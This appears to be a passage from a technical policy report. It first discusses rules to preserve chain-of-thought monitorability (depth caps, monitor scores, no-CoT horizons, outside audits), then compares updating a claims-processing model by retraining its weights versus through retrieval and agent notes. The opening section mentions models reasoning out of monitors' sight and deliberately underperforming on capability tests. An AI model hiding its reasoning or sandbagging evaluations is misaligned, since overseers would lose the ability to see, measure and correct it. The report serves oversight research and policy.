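| Published no-CoT horizon | The length of task a model can do without written steps | Choose tasks on which the model does badly | As time the model spends thinking in secret |
| Outside review of architecture | What reviewers find in the design and training records | Narrow the reviewers' access | As approval of the whole model |

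A depth cap needs a unit, and the neuralese post uses one from the researcher Fabien Roger, who counts "heavy" serial operations, such as matrix multiplications, between one piece of human-readable output and the next. Roger's threshold for leaving the current style of reasoning is 100,000 operations, which the post lowers to 10,000. By the post's count of five such operations per layer, the 94-layer model Qwen3-235B-A22B uses 470 in a forward pass. A model with an effective depth of 240 layers, the illustrative figure for Astra, would use 1,200.

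Both thresholds come from attempts to define neuralese and would be loose as caps. Even the limit of 10,000 would let a company increase that depth eightfold. A tighter cap, such as 2,000, would stop gradual increases much sooner. An inspector with access to the model's code could check the number fairly easily, but would need to count the maximum number of loops if the model used more on hard tokens. The main weakness of a depth cap is that depth doesn't determine what a model can do with it. If Pachocki's figure is right, a cap at twice GPT-4's depth would have allowed Astra, and so would not have prevented its fall in monitorability.

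A minimum score would address that problem more directly, because it would apply regardless of why a model's score fell. Guan and colleagues have published most of the datasets in OpenAI's test suite, so other laboratories could run the same tests. Publication also makes it easier to train a model on the tests, so a regulator would need to keep some of them secret. It would also need to specify which monitor everyone uses.

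A rule should set separate minimums for the share of bad cases a monitor catches and the share of harmless cases it clears. The g-mean² score multiplies these two rates, so a monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, the same as one that catches 80% and clears 90%. Over 100,000 harmless cases, however, the first would raise 20,000 false alarms and the second 10,000.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a cheaper test, in which a language model grades reasoning for legibility and for coverage, which is roughly whether the text contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the answer. A developer could run this test on every version of a model, but it doesn't measure faithfulness, so a high grade would not be enough to show that a model was safe.

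Published horizons would show how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that developers need to establish which dangerous capabilities a model has without written reasoning. A horizon measured on competition maths doesn't establish this, so a useful rule would also require results for tasks such as sabotage or hacking. If a model deliberately underperformed, its measured horizon would be too short.

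The public can easily misunderstand these figures. *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation* (Galetti, 2026) describes Astra's architecture as requiring written reasoning only intermittently, "equivalent by some measures to about 30 minutes of human calculation". The 30 minutes is an estimate of Astra's no-CoT horizon, not a gap between written steps. Better training can lengthen this horizon, so it isn't a property of the architecture either.

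Outside reviewers could check all three numbers. Dean Ball, a policy specialist at OpenAI, argued during the Astra dispute that people were trying to settle a technical question on social media with almost no reliable information. He compared this to arguing about a public company's finances without audited accounts. He wants legislation that establishes independent technical audits, with experts free to speak candidly to the government and the public. Pachocki also wants mandatory safety standards, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

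Korbak, Wang and Balesni take a stricter position in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter they wrote after OpenAI dismissed them. According to Understanding AI, they write that as long as companies rely on monitorability for safety, they "should not move forward with developments that further decrease monitorability". Taken literally, this would cover much more than loops. It could even block ordinary improvements in pretraining, since these also help models reason without writing their reasoning down.

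A cap on depth combined with a minimum score would be less sweeping. The cap would prevent a sudden jump in hidden computation, even one that existing tests missed. The score would catch a decline with other causes. Both would need reviewers who could see the design and run their own tests.

### What companies and governments had adopted by December 2026

No laboratory or government seems to have put a numerical depth cap or a minimum monitorability score into force by the start of December 2026, although companies may have unpublished internal limits. The closest thing to a public limit is in Astra's system card, where OpenAI wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. OpenAI did not say what the limit was, so nobody outside the company can tell how close its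 later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came to it.

On 9 October OpenAI went a little further and agreed that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. This statement acknowledged the need for a commitment but did not make one. Before OpenAI fired them, the three researchers had been central to efforts to agree a standard across laboratories, according to a comment quoted by Zvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

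Companies have partly adopted the joint paper's advice on publishing results. Korbak noted in his talk that system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to discuss monitorability. In its code of practice, the EU asks for reports on monitorability but sets no minimum level for models.

Outside review has made the most progress. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess, among other claims, whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its safeguards. The assessors can get access to source code and unfinished versions of models where an evaluation needs it, but OpenAI's list of materials for Apollo's first stage has no separate item for architecture.

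The terms give the reviewers some independence. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Zvi argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. The arrangement is also a voluntary pilot, so outsiders have no power under it to stop OpenAI from training or releasing a model that reasons less in text.

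## Updating a system by changing its weights

Under Design B, the claims office has to change the model's weights every time a rule changes. This takes little computation for a model of this size. The larger burden is the time needed to check the new version, because training a model on one new fact often damages other knowledge stored in its weights.

### Five ways to change the weights

The most expensive method is new pretraining, in which a developer starts from random weights and trains the model on trillions of tokens. Continued pretraining continues the same kind of training on an existing model, using newer text. Full fine-tuning also changes every weight but uses far fewer examples, usually questions paired with the answers the developer wants.

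A low-rank adapter, often called LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. A matrix of 6,000 by 6,000 has 36 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter for that matrix has only 192,000, about 0.5% as many.

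Direct editing, or knowledge editing, changes a single fact. ROME treats some of the model's matrices as a store that returns an output vector for each input vector. It finds the input vector that represents the fact's subject, works out which output vector would produce the new answer, and changes the matrix so that the input returns that output. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once. MEND instead trains a second network that turns an ordinary fine-tuning step into a more local change.

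A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Running the model forwards takes two of the six operations. Working backwards from the error takes the other four, two to trace the error through the layers and two to calculate how each weight should change. An adapter avoids most of that last calculation, so it needs about four operations instead of six.

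The table applies this rule to the office's 30-billion-parameter model. The amounts of text for the two kinds of pretraining are assumptions, and the times are calculated for a chip that does 400 trillion operations a second.

| Method | What changes | Training tokens | Operations | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pretraining | Every weight, from a random start | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 214 years |
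| Continued pretraining | Every weight | 10 billion | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 52 days |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | 20.8 million | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ | 2.6 hours |
| Low-rank adapter | A small added set of weights | 20.8 million | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.7 hours |
| Direct editing | Parts of a few matrices | One fact | Very few | Usually seconds to minutes |

Pretraining again on 1,000 chips would take about 78 days, which is too slow for weekly rule changes. Full fine-tuning is quick but needs several chips, because training software commonly stores about 16 bytes per parameter, or 480 gigabytes for this model, and a typical chip holds 80 gigabytes. Adapters need much less memory and are easier to archive. A year of weekly adapters would take up about 17 gigabytes if they all attach to the same original model, while full copies of the weights would take up 3.1 terabytes.

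### The computing cost of a weekly update

Suppose a rule changes on Monday. The office gives Design A the new text, has it decide 40,000 recent claims, and trains Design B on those claims and decisions. At 520 tokens each, the examples contain 20.8 million tokens, so full fine-tuning takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁸ operations. Producing the examples takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, nearly five times as many, because Design A must read the rules and write out its reasoning for each claim.

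The total is about half of the 4.1 × 10¹⁹ operations that Design B saves in a day. The saving falls to about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations a day if the alternative is Design A with a cached rulebook. But caching also reduces the computation needed to produce the examples, so Design B would still make up for the computation used by the update in about a day and a half. Failed training runs would make little difference, since even 10 attempts on the same examples would use less computation than Design B saves in a day compared with uncached Design A.

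Design B would also learn Design A's mistakes. If the new rule affects 2% of claims, about 800 of the 40,000 examples involve it. At five minutes each, a clerk would need about 67 hours to check them. A rarer rule that applies to one claim in 10,000 would appear in only about four examples, so the office would have to add more.

### Claims decided while the new version waits

If testing takes three days, Design B keeps applying the old rule for three days after the change. With 100,000 claims a day and 2% of them affected, it decides about 6,000 claims under the wrong rule. Some of those decisions will still be right, because a claim that arrived on day 10 is in time whether the limit is 30 days or 60. But the office might have to review all 6,000, which would take a clerk 500 hours.

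Producing the examples and training the model would lengthen the release lag by only about half a day, or another 1,000 affected claims. About 10 hours of that would be spent on Design A deciding 40,000 claims, at the pace it would need to handle a normal day's claims.

A faster chip would therefore do little to reduce the lag, but advance notice would help much more. If the office gets the final text of a rule four days before the rule takes effect, it can train and test the new version in time to switch over on the right day. If a court ruling takes effect at once, the office would have to hold the affected claims or accept some outdated decisions.

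### Forgetting what the model already knew

The office needs those three days because an update can damage parts of the model that nobody meant to change. Researchers use the term "catastrophic forgetting" for a severe loss of earlier knowledge or skill. This happens because a network uses many of the same weights for different facts and tasks.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, measured forgetting by teaching a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, then testing it on separate general-knowledge questions. The score, based on how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones, fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and by 71% with low-rank adapters, so training fewer weights did not prevent most of the forgetting.

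O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a sequence of rule changes in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*. They taught 20 invented facts to Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, merging each update into the weights before starting the next. For example, one fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. One version of the training repeated the same statement in two formats, and the other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences.

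After all 20 updates, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first 19 facts, compared with 46% when it was trained on varied examples. On a second set of facts, the scores were 2.9% with repetition and 36.8% with varied examples. Even right after learning a fact through repetition, the model often recited it without answering the question, for instance when asked how to melt solid Zorvathine.

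How well the model retained a fact depended mainly on how the researchers taught it later facts. When they taught it 10 more facts by repetition, it retained 8% to 9% accuracy on the original fact, however they had taught that one. When they used varied examples for the later facts, it retained 44% to 48%. Part of this difference may be due to larger updates, since repeating a sentence moved the weights further than the same number of steps on varied text. An office can't protect an old rule just by teaching it to the model well, because next month's training could still displace it.

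For facts about which the model could no longer answer any questions correctly, 69% of its wrong answers contained material from a fact learned later. In the office, this would be like a model applying this week's new deadline to other types of claim. Even with varied examples, 20 updates lowered the model's average on a small set of general tests from 81.0% to 62.3%. Its score for applying a fact supplied in its prompt also fell, from 83.3% to 73.9%.

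These facts were chosen to contradict common knowledge, and the model was small, so a real rulebook might cause less trouble. The office can also avoid this build-up by starting from the same original model every week and training it on decisions that cover the whole current rulebook. Each version may still forget something, but the losses don't carry over to the next. But the model has to relearn every rule each time, so 800 examples of the new rule alone would not be enough.

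### Damage to connected facts

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, measured how far the damage from an update spreads. They built a network of 432,562 facts from Wikipedia, linking any two that mention the same person, place or thing. They used low-rank adapters to teach four models, with 2 to 31 billion parameters, to replace true facts with false ones, such as that Lyon is the capital of France. The training data included several hundred unrelated questions to help preserve the rest of the models' knowledge.

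The models still got many connected facts wrong that they had previously got right. This happened in about 36% of the tests pooled across the four models, and errors appeared even five links away from the change. Similar names explain little of this error rate, since 90% of the pairs had names with little in common and the rate for those pairs was still about 35%.

The most vulnerable facts were those whose answer also appeared in many other facts, even though models generally know popular facts best. The closest equivalent in a rulebook is a definition that dozens of rules share, such as what counts as the date of receipt. Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that the office should test such definitions after every update, even unrelated ones. The evidence is indirect, however, because they tested encyclopaedic facts and taught the models falsehoods.

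### Edits that don't reach the consequences

Changing one fact should also change some related facts. If a footballer moves from a club in Paris to one in Miami, the country he plays in changes too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls these consequences ripple effects and tests whether direct editing produces them.

The study tested three editing methods, ROME, MEMIT and MEND, on models available at the time. It counted only edits that had successfully changed the fact itself, and left out questions that depended on background knowledge the model lacked. Some questions required the model to combine the new fact with another, while others checked that unrelated facts had not changed. Average accuracy was only 38% to 66%. The models nearly always applied an edit when the subject was given another name, but did much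 worse when they had to draw a logical conclusion from it. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of the three methods.

Suppose the office edits a model's weights to change the filing deadline for storm claims from 30 days to 60. Another rule requires a reminder 10 days before the deadline, so the reminder should move from day 20 to day 50. The edited model might give the new deadline but still send the reminder on day 20.

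Later research also casts doubt on the success rates for the edited facts themselves. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compares the usual tests with more realistic ones, using a fresh copy of the model for each edit. ROME's success rate fell from 96% to 74% on one set of questions and from 96% to 59% on another. According to *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), even the best methods often succeed through shortcuts, which researchers can expose with questions that contain a negation. An edited model may have learned to produce "60 days" whenever it sees "storm deadline", whatever the question.

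A long series of edits can ruin a model. *MEMOIR* (2025) tested editing methods on a Llama 3 model and averaged their scores for learning the new facts, handling rewordings and leaving other facts unchanged. After 7,000 edits, MEMIT scored 0.00 and the paper's own method, also called MEMOIR, scored 0.92. MEMOIR still scored 0.88 after 15,000 edits. But an office that changes one rule a week makes only about 52 edits a year, so the number of edits matters less to it than whether each edit also updates the rules that depend on the changed one.

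For larger updates, ordinary training may work better than editing. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) tests editing methods on 500,000 questions about real changes made over six months to Wikidata, a public database of facts. The methods did not work well at that scale. Repeated fine-tuning could do better when the researchers merged the resulting models, and so could looking up the facts.

### More invention after learning new facts

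Training on unfamiliar facts can also make a model more likely to invent answers about things it used to know. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, each question many times with different prompts and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

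The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the training set contained only unknown facts, the model got 37.5% of the test questions right if the researchers stopped training at the best point, but only 25.8% if they continued until it had learned every example. On facts the model had reliably known before, accuracy dropped from 95.6% to 55.8%.

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the results with a simple equation,

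$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u,$$

where k and u are the learned known and learned unknown examples, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the examples are known and half unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 41%. Once it has learned the unknown half too, it should score about 36%.

They tested two remedies, stopping training early and removing unknown facts from the training set. Both work well for teaching a model a style or a skill, but they don't help the office much. Here the unknown fact is the new rule, and a model that stops training before learning it will keep applying the old one.

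In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) attribute this forgetting to the model representing similar facts in overlapping ways, so that learning one interferes with the others. The more the representations overlap, the more the model forgets. If so, learning a new deadline for storm claims would be more likely to make it forget a rule about flood claims than one about stolen bicycles. Freezing some of the weights reduced the errors but also kept the model from learning new facts. Self-distillation, which also trains the updated model to keep its answers close to its earlier ones, let it learn new facts while forgetting less.

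### Newer ways to limit the damage

Several recent methods improve the training examples. SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) describe in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trains a model to write its own training examples. The model reads a passage and writes statements that follow from it, and the researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on them. If the copy then answers questions about the passage better, they train the model to write more statements like those.

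Without seeing the passage, the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%, while training on SEAL's examples raised it to 47.0%, slightly better than training on examples written by the much larger GPT-4.1 (46.3%). When the model was trained on 200 passages together, SEAL scored 43.8%. Accuracy on earlier passages still fell as the model was trained on new ones. Each trial took 30 to 45 seconds, so the 500 or so trials needed to train the model would take four to six hours if run one after another. An office could do that once and reuse the trained model to write examples, but 47% accuracy is far too low for deciding claims.

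Another approach is to keep the updated model close to the original. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model on maths, science and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The model copied given answers in supervised fine-tuning, whereas in reinforcement learning it wrote its own and received a reward for correct ones. When the two methods reached equal skill on a new task, reinforcement learning had left the model's older abilities almost intact, while supervised fine-tuning had damaged them.

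They found that a single measurement predicted the amount of forgetting. It compares the probabilities that the original model π₀ and the updated model π give to possible answers, averaged over questions x from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. If the original model approves a claim with 50% probability, an update that raises this to 60% gives a divergence of 0.02, and one that raises it to 90% gives 0.51. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small test network and 71% in the language models. In the small network, supervised fine-tuning on answers chosen to keep the divergence as low as possible led to even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore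 seems to come from staying close to the original model, which it tends to do because it trains the model on answers the model was already fairly likely to give.

The office could calculate this number from the new claims alone, as a warning before the full tests. It is less clear that reinforcement learning would teach new rules well, because these experiments used it to teach skills, not facts.

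Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, apply the same idea without a reward. One copy of the model has a worked demonstration in its prompt and guides a second copy, which has no demonstration, using answers the second copy writes. They report that the model learns new skills and knowledge better than with supervised fine-tuning, and forgets much less. In the claims office, a model that can see the rules could similarly teach one that can't.

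O'Neill and colleagues' experiment with invented facts gave a less favourable result. A student that learned from its own answers kept 27% to 31% accuracy on earlier facts, compared with 13% when it learned from the teacher's answers. But supervised fine-tuning on varied examples preserved 46% accuracy. Forcing each adapter to change the model in a different direction from the earlier ones made almost no difference.

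Lin and colleagues' sparse memory fine-tuning limits which weights an update can reach. They replaced part of one layer with a memory of a million slots, of which each token uses only a tiny fraction. For each batch of new text, they updated only the 500 slots with the highest scores on

$$\text{score}(i)=\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}\,\log\frac{1001}{b_i+1}.$$

Here cᵢ is how often the new text uses slot i, and bᵢ is how many of 1,000 batches of ordinary text use it. A slot that every ordinary batch uses scores zero, because log(1001/1001) is zero. The update doesn't change that slot as long as enough other slots score higher. The model learned the 1,000 trivia facts at least as well as it did with the other methods, and its score on the separate questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% or 89% with the others.

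That is the largest improvement among these methods, but most existing models have no such memory. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added one to an already trained model in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* by replacing parts of three layers, then retraining the model to recover its lost abilities. The modified model forgot less than a fully fine-tuned one, but it had only half a billion parameters, and the best rule for choosing slots differed between the two datasets they tried. It is therefore not yet clear whether the same change would work on the office's model.

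In rehearsal, the developer mixes old material into the new training data, which needs no change to the model's design. Zhang and colleagues rehearsed a small set of popular facts, and this preserved more of the model's earlier training than choosing facts at random or by similarity to the update. The office could rehearse the definitions its rules use most often.

### Repeating the tests after every update

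None of these methods removes forgetting entirely, and the damage can appear far from the rule that changed, where a test of the new rule alone would miss it. A random sample of 1,000 claims isn't enough to test the new rule either, because only about 20 would involve it. With so few, chance could move a 90% accuracy figure by about 13 percentage points either way. The office should test several hundred affected claims separately, along with rules that depend on the changed one and questions that mention the old deadline. O'Neill and colleagues found that the model often still gave forgotten facts a higher probability than it had before learning them, so an old rule may persist in the weights and resurface.

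For the other rules, the office can run a day's claims through both the old and new versions of Design B. This takes about 11 hours per version if the model decides one claim at a time. Decisions should change only among the 2,000 or so affected claims. If 0.5% of the other 98,000 also changed, clerks would have 490 decisions to examine, which would take about 41 hours. Some of these changes might be improvements, but each would need an explanation.

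The office also has to repeat its audits, because an update could make the model more sensitive to clerks' notes without changing its average accuracy. It has to retest the probes too, because a probe that has stopped working gives no warnings, and the absence of warnings would look like good behaviour by the model.

Cutting testing from three days to one would reduce the number of claims decided under the old rule from 6,000 to 2,000. But if the shorter test missed a fault that changed 5% of all decisions, the fault would affect 35,000 claims before the next weekly release. If outdated and faulty decisions are equally bad, the shorter test would be better only if it raised the chance of missing such a fault by less than about 11 percentage points.

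## Updating a system by changing its notes, documents and tools

Under Design A, the claims office changes a rule by editing a document, without changing the model's weights. The edit takes minutes and can't erase anything the model learned in training. But the new text has no effect until the search software finds it and the model applies it to a claim, and either step can fail without an error message.

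### From an edited rule to a changed decision

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a request and puts them into the model's prompt. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), companies now use RAG by default when a model has to answer questions about their own documents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists fast-changing subjects and tasks where the answer must come from an authoritative source among the cases where retrieval helps most, and questions about a claims rulebook fit both descriptions.

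An update has five steps. An editor writes the new version of the rule and gives it a start date. Software splits the document into chunks and indexes each one by its words or by a vector that represents its meaning. When a claim arrives, the search selects the chunks that match it best. The model reads them and applies the rule. Finally, someone checks that the right decisions have changed.

*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a fairly typical search. The chunks were 1,000 tokens long and overlapped by 300, so a cut was less likely to separate a sentence from its context. For each question, the software found 20 candidate chunks by comparing vectors. A second model then ranked them, and the best four went into the prompt.

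The share of affected claims that get the new rule is

$$p = p_{\text{find}} \times p_{\text{apply}},$$

where the first factor is the share for which the search finds the rule, and the second is how often the model applies the rule once it has it. If these are 98% and 95%, the new rule reaches about 93% of the affected claims. With 2,000 affected claims a day, the office would fail to apply it to about 140.

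The office can also put a changing rule into a tool. If a deadline checker stores the limit for each type of claim, changing 30 days to 60 in one place updates every check, and ordinary software tests can confirm the change. A tool that reads live data, such as a register of public holidays, doesn't need an edit. But the model has to call the tool, give it the right type of claim and use the reply. In Anthropic's test with a rigged calculator, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly kept its own answer and ignored the tool's. After a rule change, the same behaviour would keep the old deadline in use.

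### Notes that an agent writes from experience

An AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools, can also write notes on its own attempts and read them before later ones. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a method, ACE, that keeps these notes as a "playbook" of short, separate items. The model attempts a task and marks which items helped or misled it. A second copy of the model draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns them into new items or corrections. Ordinary software then merges these into the playbook and removes near-duplicates.

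Editing notes one item at a time avoids what the paper calls context collapse, which can happen when a model rewrites all its notes at once. In one run of an earlier method, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes.

On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, ACE raised the average score of DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4% to 59.4%. The score still reached 57.2% when the agent had no access to the correct answers during practice, because it could see whether its code ran successfully. Building the playbook took 2.6 hours, compared with 15 hours for GEPA, a rival method. A longer playbook makes every prompt longer, but caching recovers most of the added cost, and it cut the bill for input tokens by 82.6% in a test with GPT-5.1. *Meta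 Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a method that also revises the procedure for writing notes, and reports that it trains 13.6 times faster than ACE.

ReasoningBank (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores general strategies. After each task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded, then writes several notes, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the lesson. Failed attempts produce warnings. On WebArena, a set of website tasks, the method raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% and cut the average number of steps from 9.7 to 8.3. It requires extra model calls to judge each attempt and write the notes. The judge was right only 72.7% of the time on one group of tasks, but simulated judges with 70% to 90% accuracy gave similar results.

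Anti-Persistence, a method from October 2026, keeps the records of an agent's past attempts but discards the lessons drawn from them. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, argue that a mistaken lesson can return after it is deleted, because the agent can learn it again from the records of attempts that relied on it. With their method, the agent retrieves relevant records for each new task and either uses them directly or writes temporary guidance, which it discards afterwards. It chooses between these options based on what worked on similar tasks, with a small penalty for extra model calls.

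| Method | What it adds | What it revises or deletes |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | Short lessons, one item at a time | Corrects single items and removes near-duplicates |
| ReasoningBank | Strategies and warnings | Nothing |
| Anti-Persistence | Full records of attempts and their results | Discards its guidance after every task |

Across three benchmarks and three models, Anti-Persistence averaged 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for storing only records, 49.0% for storing only lessons, and 49.3% for storing both. It also made the fewest model calls on average. When Wang and colleagues changed their method to keep its guidance, success on simulated household tasks fell from 54.7% to 26.7% with Llama 4 Scout, but only from 96.0% to 92.7% with Qwen3-Coder-Next. They did not test ACE or ReasoningBank, so the results don't show which of the three methods is best.

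Letting an agent write its own notes would be risky in the claims office because the office seldom learns whether a decision was right. On a financial labelling task where ACE had no correct answers to learn from, its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. The office would get some feedback from appeals, but claimants appeal against refusals and almost never against mistaken approvals, so an agent that learned from appeals could gradually become too lenient.

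### Retrieval compared with fine-tuning

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023) compared further training with retrieval as ways to teach a trained model the contents of a body of text. Yang and colleagues write that in such comparisons, which mostly used questions that need a single fact, retrieval often did as well as further training or better. Their own study tested three seven-billion-parameter models on questions that combine several facts about events in 2024, after the models' training had ended. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%.

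| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new information | 27.6% | 27.8% | 32.6% |
| Further training on the text | 32.0% | 32.9% | 39.2% |
| Retrieval | 65.4% | 67.2% | 75.3% |
| Training on questions and answers | 81.3% | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Training on questions and answers scored highest, but it had an advantage that an office would have to pay to reproduce. One model wrote the training questions and another wrote the test questions from the same passages, so some may have been very similar. The trained models had also practised the test format, while the models that used retrieval saw only three examples of it. When the new information was available only as text, as a new rule usually is, retrieval gained 38 to 43 percentage points and training gained 4 to 7.

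*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of update in agents that learn from their own attempts. The agent, Qwen3.5-9B, attempted 109 tasks in four settings: a code repository, a suite of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. The researchers scored each task before the agent could learn from it, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks. The agent succeeded 28.8% of the time without learning, 49.4% with records of earlier attempts in its prompt, and 37.0% when reinforcement learning updated its weights.

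Doing both gave 51.6%. The 2.2-point gain over the best notes-only version could be chance, given the variation between runs, but reinforcement learning also raised the average under each of the other three ways of choosing records. A second training method, self-distillation, scored 27.1% on its own, slightly worse than no learning. The study used one fairly small model, so the gains may differ in size for the office's model.

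### When the search misses the rule

Retrieval moves part of the reliability problem from the model to the search software. If the search returns the wrong passage, the model may apply it faithfully, and the decision will look well supported. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026), which proposes an alternative to retrieval, explains that chunking can separate a rule from its exceptions, that a search returning a fixed number of passages can leave out a necessary one, and that the passages must share limited space in the prompt.

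Suppose one chunk contains the new 60-day limit for storm claims and the next contains an exception for holiday homes. If the search finds only the first, the model will approve late claims for holiday homes. The log of retrieved rules will show the omission. Two versions of a rule that differ by a single number will score almost equally in a search by meaning, so the software should filter rules by date before ranking them, using whichever date decides which version applies.

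Putting the whole rulebook in every prompt avoids failed searches, but models can overlook or misread relevant passages in a long text. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that models work better with long, detailed playbooks and can pick out what matters, though they concede that some tasks need only brief instructions. The office can test its own model by running the same claims once with only the relevant rule and once with all 6,000 tokens of rules. If the model gets more claims right with the short prompt, the extra rules are reducing its accuracy.

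One remedy is to show a note only while it is useful. The method in *REM* (2026) gives a coding agent a record of earlier work when the agent is struggling, then removes the record. This method would suit advice on how to handle difficult claims but not the rules themselves, because a model that confidently applies an old deadline won't appear to be struggling.

### When the model has the rule and doesn't follow it

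A model may receive the right rule and still answer from its training. *ClashEval* (2024) measured this with questions where either the model's own answer or the supplied text was correct, but not both. When the text was correct, the models kept their own wrong answer 4% to 7% of the time, and in some other cases they gave an answer that matched neither. *FineTuneBench* (2024) also warns that models don't reliably follow supplied text, especially when it conflicts with their training.

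The opposite error was much more common. When the text was wrong and the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o followed the text 61% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 31%. These models are old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current models. But the comparison suggests that an office should worry at least as much about mistakes in its documents as about a model ignoring those documents. If an editor types 6 days instead of 60, the model may well refuse hundreds of valid claims.

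If a model ignores a new rule, the log will contain the new rule, but the decision will follow the old one. The office can confirm the cause with the edited-passage test it uses for citations. Training old rules into the same model could make the problem worse, since O'Neill and colleagues found that repeated updates to the weights also weakened a model's ability to apply a fact in its prompt.

### Errors that an agent copies from itself

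An agent that stores its own decisions as examples can repeat its mistakes. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that when a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output usually resembled the stored output, whether or not that output was correct. They tested several ways of choosing what to store, mostly with GPT-4o-mini.

| What the agent stored | Questions about patient records | Driving decisions |
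|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the initial examples | 16.9% | 40.5% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% |
| Attempts that a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% |
| Attempts that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% |

Storing every attempt was worse than storing nothing new. Using a model to filter the attempts helped with patient records, but on driving the agent still did worse than with its initial examples. Deleting records that the agent rarely retrieved, or that had led to poor results, also helped. By contrast, ReasoningBank still worked with an inaccurate judge, perhaps because it turns failures into warnings and general advice, while Xiong and colleagues' agents used each stored attempt as an example to imitate.

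In the office, copied errors would appear as the same mistake in a run of similar claims, each with an earlier faulty decision among its retrieved examples. The office would have to remove the first faulty example and every later decision that copied it, not just correct the latest one.

Even notes from correct examples can become unreliable if a model keeps rewriting them. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes. They had it update its notes after each puzzle, with the correct solution available. After several rounds, it could solve only about half of the puzzles. When it instead wrote notes on all 19 together, it still solved every one.

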